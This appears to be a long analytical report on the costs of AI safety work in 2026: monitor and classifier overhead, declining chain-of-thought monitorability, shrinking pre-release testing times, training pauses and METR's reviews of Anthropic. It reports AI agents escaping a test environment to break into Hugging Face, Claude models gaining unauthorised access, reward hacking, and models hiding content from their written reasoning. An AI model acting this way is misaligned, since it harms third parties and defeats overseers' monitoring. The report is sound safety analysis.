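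$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

In an intermediate version, the first check was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second check, and it passed about 10% of traffic on to the second. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first check accounts for more than three-quarters of that, so the next step was to make it cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. In their example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore uses about 21,000 times less computation, so $c_1$ is practically zero. The final system passes on about 5.5% of traffic,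 which makes the average computation 0.055 units, about an eighth of what the intermediate version needs. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

The first check can have many false alarms because it only passes flagged conversations to the second check and doesn't refuse anything. Newer models and better engineering also cut the cost of the second check to a third, before counting any savings from the two-stage design.

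The probe also made the system more accurate. Its predictions were less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' predictions were with each other. The probe and the classifier therefore tended to miss different attacks, so combining them caught more. The probe was also cheaper to run than a second classifier.

#### How much of the improvement is real

The fall from 23.7% to 1% slightly overstates the saving from the new design. Opus 4.0 costs more to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the 2025 test, so the same classifier would be a smaller percentage of its cost. But Cunningham and colleagues also compared the classifiers directly and found that the new system used 3.5% of the compute of the previous generation, so most of the saving does come from the new design.

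The improvement in refusals is more doubtful. Anthropic calls the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. The intermediate version refused less than either, at 0.036%. Much of the 87% drop probably came from adjusting the threshold at which a classifier blocks a conversation. A developer can reduce refusals by raising that threshold, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

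Cunningham and colleagues also report that the new system is the hardest to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have expected to find three or four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This is good evidence that the cheaper system isn't much worse, but only moderate evidence that it is better.

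Members of the public took part in the security testing, as did government institutes in Britain and the United States, but all the evidence on cost comes from Anthropic.

#### Whether OpenAI's cost could fall in the same way

OpenAI's monitoring already uses cheap detectors at the first stage, so it can't make the same saving again. If the detectors cost almost nothing, a 20% overhead could mean that 2% of activity goes to investigators that cost ten times as much as the activity, or that 10% goes to investigators that cost twice as much. OpenAI hasn't published the share of activity sent to investigators or what they cost. In both cases, halving the false alarms at the first stage would nearly halve the overhead, as long as most alarms are false.

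The two companies also monitor for different things. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect a user seeking help with certain weapons, usually within one conversation. OpenAI's investigators look for a model doing something it shouldn't, possibly over a long session in which each step looks innocent. Because the tasks differ, Anthropic's 1% cost doesn't prove that OpenAI's 20% is wasteful. But it shows that the cost of a safeguard can fall more than twentyfold in a year, so anyone who calls a running cost necessary should say which method they mean.

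### What users pay

OpenAI also monitors what customers do with Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that this monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. If the cost is about 20%, OpenAI released the model despite a tax twice as high as the one Leike thought might be prohibitive for a language model sold to businesses.

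Customers may not see this cost on their bills. According to eWeek, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the spokesperson was describing an internal research cost, so the assurance may not cover monitoring of customers' own use. A company can also recover a cost indirectly, for example by cutting prices more slowly than it otherwise would.

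OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and long-running agent tasks. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task just stops.

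False alarms are a bigger problem on long tasks because they add up over many checks, just as wrong refusals add up over many steps. If each check has a 0.05% chance of raising a false alarm and errors are independent, an agent that goes through 1,000 checks has a 39% chance of triggering at least one. A company that runs agents overnight might care much more about this risk than about a 20% increase in compute.

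OpenAI has not said how often Astra's checks interrupt legitimate work. It expects the safeguards to interfere more at launch than it ultimately intends, and plans to adjust them. It also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. This was meant to keep the abilities from attackers, but it also kept them from people outside the group who defend computer systems.

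These interruptions are a performance tax, although they wouldn't appear in Astra's scores on ordinary tests if OpenAI ran those tests without the monitor. The compute figures don't include them either. A developer that wants to advertise low overhead could use a crude monitor that takes little compute but interrupts users with false alarms.

### When less of the reasoning is visible

Classifiers are getting cheaper, but checks on models that act as agents are becoming less informative, because monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning.

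The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, tracks how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rated by how long they would take a student good at competition mathematics. Without written working, Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving certain things out of their reasoning when AISI asked them to,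 though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't report how often models do this unasked.

Developers report the same trend. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still considers the model's written reasoning legible and informative.

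The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, which is what pretraining teaches them. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues caution that these abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

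The same spending on monitoring may therefore provide less assurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor adds 20% to the cost of inference and catches 90% of serious misbehaviour. If a new model is less transparent and the monitor catches only 60%, it costs the same but misses four times as much. Adding a second monitor that also catches 60%, with completely independent errors, would double the monitoring cost, and the two together would still miss 16%, compared with 10% originally.

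In the formula for a two-stage check, the cost depends on $f$, the share of activity that the first stage passes on to the second. If the first stage detects less, it also passes on less, so the cost might fall because the monitor has become worse. A lower cost is good news only if someone has separately tested how much the monitor still catches.

A drop in alerts is ambiguous in the same way. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have revealed less to the monitor. Another OpenAI test favours the first explanation because it measured the models' actions. The models could attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none, though a model may behave better when it recognises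 a test.

Monitoring may still be useful. Astra still has to write out its reasoning for problems that are long and difficult enough, and OpenAI has found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Monitors can also examine a model's actions, and the detectors at the first stage of OpenAI's system read internal activity, so they don't need written reasoning.

But the investigators at the second stage do use it, and the detectors may be hard to adapt to the investigators' job. Anthropic could train its probe on large numbers of artificial conversations about weapons because people broadly know what those look like. Real examples of a model seriously working against its developer are much rarer, as the five months without a top-level alert suggest. AISI writes in *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.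 When Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now" (reported by The Stack).

A developer could accept the monitorability tax to keep the reasoning readable, but that would add to the cost of every query, on top of the cost of the monitor.

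## How long safety work has delayed AI models

Safety work takes time as well as computing power, and Leike calls the delay the time-to-deployment tax. AI companies have published enough dates to show how long some tests and pauses lasted. It is harder to say how much these delayed a model's release, since companies rarely announce when they would otherwise have released it.

### Testing times from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

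Safety work got faster at first. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports a drop from nine months to three between GPT-3 and late 2022, though these figures include training as well as checking.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and it released the model seven months later, in March 2023. The August date comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked.

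In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made its safety tests much shorter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate its models. GPT-4's testers had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less. TechBriefly (2025) reports that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. A test lasting a few days might well have missed them.

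OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the intermediate versions it gave to testers were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation could have shortened the tests without making them worse, much as reusing code shortened the alignment process. But it doesn't explain another complaint in the report, that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, weaker models. In these tests, experts train a model further to see how dangerous it could become.

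The list of testing times shows how long some outside testers had before each release:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, including 3 of evaluation |
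| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio works on preventing pandemics. Their tests differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Companies also often publish no figure. Still, the large drop came in 2024, and since then the times have gone up and down without a clear trend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would just meet that, but none of the later figures in the table would.

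These figures show how much time testers had, which may be very different from how long testing delayed the release. A company can fix its release date first and give testers whatever time is left. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though AISI couldn't properly test the final version of its safeguards. Outside verification of those safeguards therefore didn't delay the release.

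### The Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns in the summer of 2026. The pause followed a failure in safety tests that measured how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. In July, agents in the tests escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal research model did most of this, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. Astra, which OpenAI was still preparing for release, was not involved.

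The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
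- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about the message board. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage. It repaired the affected system and resumed testing, but the people in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.
- **11 to 13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
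- **19 to 21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the 17 July contact. It also reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI built the current system after studying the incident, so it had the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, didn't prevent it.

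### What OpenAI paused

After tracing the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume.

A second reason for delay followed within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Forlini reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point to work out further safeguards.

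These two events held up three different things: training, use inside the company, and release.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, 21 days after the announcement about Astra. OpenAI hasn't said when this hold began, but it was in place by 18 August, so it lasted at least 10 days. If it began when OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The hold affected runs for future versions of Astra, so it could delay later models but probably not the version released in September.

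Delays to internal use are harder to measure. OpenAI's staff use its models as coding agents, so withholding a model from them can slow research as well as sales. OpenAI says Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations before staff could use it, and that its use was then restricted for a period. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules, and said on 18 August that a "significant number" of these workloads were still paused. It hasn't published how long any of these steps took.

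OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model went first to a limited set of organisations and that access widened over the following days.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its announcement of 7 August, but the length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had never published a release date. If it had planned to release Astra on 20 August, for example, the delay was 14 days. There was probably some delay, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the government it planned one. The announcement can't account for more than 27 days of delay unless OpenAI had already missed its planned date by 7 August. If OpenAI wouldn't have released Astra before 20 July anyway, the incident and the Critical finding together delayed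 it by at most 45 days.

### What Anthropic paused

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, AISI reported another case from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company afterwards paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some parts were still waiting for human review or a better monitor.

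The same post reveals slowdowns before the incidents. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks that models train on) for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and removed those until they were fixed. The post describing the freeze doesn't say that training stopped, so the freeze may have delayed models by much less than a month.

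Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had finished the work by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on it, the total was 25 person-years. This would have had little effect on the release date of any particular model, but customers waited longer for new features.

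Mythos Preview also had to pass a new 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic's own staff could use it widely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The model passed, and Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February. A one-day review could hardly have affected the release date.

The public waited much longer for access. *Claude Mythos* calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from public use altogether, because it could have given attackers ways into nearly all major software. Anthropic released a safer version in June, more than three months after the first internal use. Part of that time must have gone into finishing the model. The rest was mainly a response to the danger the tests had found, which a quicker test would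 also have found.

### How much of the delay was verification

The companies did four kinds of work during these pauses, and only some of it was checking:

| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing security | Isolated risky work from the internet and internal networks | Moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation | None |
| Building monitors | Extended monitoring to all training and evaluations with tools for its strongest models | Built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test | Independent of the model, not the developer |
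| Gathering evidence of alignment | Ran smaller training runs and evaluations before the largest run | Reviewed its training environments and studied the incidents | Partly independent of the model, not the developer |
| Outside review | Planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations | Planned a review by METR | Independent of the developer |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many days it spent on security and how many on verification. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them as a test, and extend monitoring, so the pause was partly for security and partly for verification. The longer hold on the largest run is the delay most likely to have been caused by verification, because OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead. But it was also waiting for its new security requirements. Axios' *Anthropic paused some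 AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports a similar mixture at Anthropic, which wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and harden its test environments.

Little of the delay seems to have come from waiting for outside reviews or tests. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their analysis of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. OpenAI hasn't said that the run was waiting for the analysis. Anthropic had resumed most training while METR's review was still only planned. OpenAI may have waited for outside tests of Astra before releasing it, but it hasn't published how long that took.

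The security work also delayed some outside checks. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests until the testers agreed to new precautions, such as confirming before each test that the model couldn't reach the internet.

Security and verification are also hard to separate when the test itself is dangerous. Nobody can find out how well a model attacks computers without letting it attack something, and both companies' incidents happened during tests of this kind. Verification therefore requires a secure place to run the tests. But OpenAI needs much of the same security for training, so attributing all of it to verification would overstate the alignment tax.

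OpenAI can reuse its isolated environments for the next model, so some of the work won't need repeating. But each new model brings more training environments to review. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and more careful reviews could take longer.

The two weeks in 2026 are therefore a poor estimate of how long the next pause would last. Companies and researchers use the word "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions to put safety before speed when the two conflict. A company that already had good monitors and secure test environments might face fewer such conflicts and not need to pause at all.

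### Why a long test may cause no delay

Safety work delays a release only if everything else is ready first. Customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and safety testers could have worked during the same weeks. If safety work takes $S$ days, other preparations take $P$ days, and both start together, the delay is

$$D = \max(0,\; S - P)$$

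For example, if other preparations take 28 days, a 21-day safety test causes no delay and a 35-day test causes a delay of 7 days. Shortening the 21-day test to three days would save no time. OpenAI may therefore have given its testers months less for o3 than for GPT-4 without saving nearly as much time itself. The formula holds only if the two kinds of work don't interfere with each other. If the safety test finds a fault and the developer has to retrain the model, some of the other preparations may have to start again.

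A pause in training doesn't necessarily delay progress by the length of the pause. When OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, it continued smaller training runs, other research and product work, and moved some staff to security and alignment. The pause may therefore have delayed its progress by less than two weeks. The delay could also have been longer if other teams needed the results or if restarting took time.

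Comparing a delayed model with one that came out on time doesn't isolate the delay caused by safety work, because the delayed models may be the most dangerous and may also be the hardest to finish for reasons unrelated to safety. For Astra, the obvious comparison would be with the release date in OpenAI's internal plans before 20 July, which OpenAI could publish.

Companies also choose which slowdowns to reveal. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. This gives them a reason to publicise a pause but stay vague about how much it set them back. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure for either.

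Public information about these delays can be incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in a post that it had paused some training for several weeks. The same post first made public the February rollback and the April freeze. Other developers may have had similar delays without disclosing them, or may have done no comparable safety work.

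### What a day of delay costs

Leike points out that every day of delay has a cost if customers would have paid for the model without the extra alignment work. The simplest estimate is

$$C = D \times (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}})$$

where $D$ is the number of days by which safety work delayed the release, $R_{\text{new}}$ is the developer's daily revenue with the new model, and $R_{\text{old}}$ is its daily revenue without it.

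For Astra, none of these numbers is public. $D$ is probably between 0 and 45. The extra revenue per day is even less certain, because OpenAI included Astra in its existing subscriptions, so a subscriber who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol paid no more. The extra revenue comes only from new subscribers, upgrades to more expensive plans, additional credits, and companies that pay for Astra by the amount of text it processes.

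Suppose, for illustration, that Astra brought in an extra \$5 million a day. A 7-day delay would then cost OpenAI \$35 million in revenue, and a 27-day delay would cost \$135 million. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving the extra customers costs money.

The formula also assumes that every missed sale is lost for good and that no other customers leave. Some customers would buy a few weeks later, which lowers the true cost, but others might switch to a competitor permanently, which would raise it. The formula leaves out the research that OpenAI would have done with Astra during the delay, and this may matter more to a company that uses its models to build the next ones.

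The loss also depends on what competitors do. If all the leading developers paused together, each would lose fewer customers than if it paused alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

### What skipping precautions costs

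The computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face incident is easier to estimate than the cost of the delay. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours on the investigation (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly by having AI agents search billions of log entries. That is equivalent to running 10,000 chips for twelve and a half days. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this computing time at \$4 million to \$15 million. OpenAI may have taken the chips from other research instead of paying for more, which would have slowed that research.

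Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also asked OpenAI for \$100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI \$100mn for hacking it* reported the request. With the highest estimate for the investigation, the total is \$115 million, the same as the loss from a 23-day delay at the invented \$5 million a day. The real cost may be much lower if OpenAI never pays Hugging Face. But the total leaves out the paused training, damage to OpenAI's reputation, and legal costs, which could make the real cost much higher now that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena.

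The precautions might have used less computing power than the investigation. The 3 million GPU-hours it took would have been enough to monitor 15 million GPU-hours of tests, at OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%. However, OpenAI couldn't have known in advance which test would go wrong, so it would have had to monitor every test with a similar risk. Monitoring them saves computing power only if it prevents more than one incident of this size per 15 million GPU-hours of tests. OpenAI hasn't published how many GPU-hours its tests use.

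Part of the two-week pause should also be attributed to the incident rather than to safety work. If OpenAI had monitored these tests from the start and acted on the warnings in May and June, it might have made the same repairs gradually while training continued. It is unclear how much of the pause this applies to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. Astra's abilities would also have required stronger safeguards regardless of the incident.

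OpenAI decided which tests to monitor, but Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. A payment to Hugging Face would shift part of the cost of that damage to OpenAI, as liability does in the economic models, and give OpenAI more reason to monitor.

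## What outside reviewers have been able to see and find

Outside review caused little of the delay in 2026, but most reviews were short and relied on what the developer chose to share. How much a review can add to a developer's self-assessment depends on how much the reviewers can see.

### Levels of access

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the findings deserve. By January 2026, auditors had reached no higher than AAL-1 in practice. At that level, they rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

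Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so a developer that wanted to prove it wasn't deceiving anyone couldn't buy an audit at either level.

Developers can also control what reviewers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers need written approval before they publish, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. By default, OpenAI gives testers the models it intends to release. When a test requires deeper access, it has provided versions without safeguards or let testers see the model's chain of thought. It offers to pay all its testers, whatever they find, though some decline payment.

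### The gap between what rules assume and what reviewers get

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) compares this access with what laws and standards seem to assume. Of the 21 instruments it examines, 17 date from after 2019 and come from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, including a vetoed California bill, serve as comparisons.

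For each instrument, they judged how much access someone would need to check the evidence it accepts. Their scale starts with a model's behaviour, then adds the developer's documents, and later the model's internals. They compared this with the access that outside reviewers routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. These are the scores for the seven cases they analyse in most detail:

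| Score | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reviewers routinely have enough access | None |
| Green and amber | Enough access for some claims only | Singapore's testing framework |
| Amber | Too little access, but secure arrangements could provide it | EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's guidelines, Council of Europe convention, OECD recommendation |
| Red | Too little access, and the tools reviewers now use widely can't close the gap | California's SB-53 |

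The ratings are five amber, one mixed and one red. Singapore does best because its framework divides safety into narrow claims that outside reviewers can test, such as whether a model is biased. SB-53 does worst because it covers catastrophic risks but dropped the outside safety checks that the vetoed bill would have required.

A red score doesn't mean a company is breaking the law, because it may be able to comply just by producing documents. The scores also depend on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement of what each text implies, and by design they exclude special one-off access.

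Seth and Sankarapu want reviewers to be able to examine models' internals. They cite a study in which linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such probes would give reviewers valuable evidence. But if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the alarms would still be false, and someone would have to investigate them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

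Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR reviews parts of those reports. The first review (METR, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both the review and Anthropic's report went through several revisions.

#### March 2026: sabotage

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed 15 claims about Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15, but accepted the overall conclusion that the risk of the model's own actions leading to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

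The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Although this was only one claim in 15, it is important because good results on the other alignment tests mean much less if a model can hide its goals.

METR also learned of two problems that the public report didn't mention. Anthropic had automatically scanned training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had checked those by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed faults in a test of how well the model could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed. The faults had probably made the model look more capable than it was, so METR worried slightly less about that result and slightly more about undetected faults in other experiments.

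Anthropic revised its report during the review. METR (2026) assessed the revised version separately and expected the public report to change in much the same way.

#### May 2026: a survey of 16 people

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that a model could take over research and development (R&D), including the research that produces stronger AI. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this danger, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

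The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as fifteen who saw no chance.

Five of the 16 people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR called this a miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, although it had read only summaries of them.

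METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

#### October 2026: misalignment

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR responded on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

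The outside reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for the low estimate matters as much as the estimate. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, its successor might be safe for the same reason. But if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm, a more capable successor might not be safe.

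#### November 2026: nearly three months inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

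METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

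*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR gained from reading the private version of the August report. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, so testing the model wouldn't have revealed the problem, and someone had to read both versions to find it.

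#### How the terms changed

| Review | People and time | What METR saw | Redactions and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Published 29 days after Anthropic's report | The full report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic hid five passages of its own report from the public, and METR found this broadly reasonable |
| 8 May | A small team, over 52 days | A supplementary document, the survey questions and answers to METR's questions | Anthropic could veto the review, but redacted nothing |
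| 20 October | Three authors, for a "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| 5 November | About 2.5 full-time staff, for 11 weeks | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could disclose that it had |

Better access didn't always give the public more to examine. In May and October, Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's reviews. In November, it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers learned METR's conclusion but couldn't check much of the reasoning behind it.

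According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Enforcing a minimum share for safety, as in Gan's model, would depend on this kind of check.

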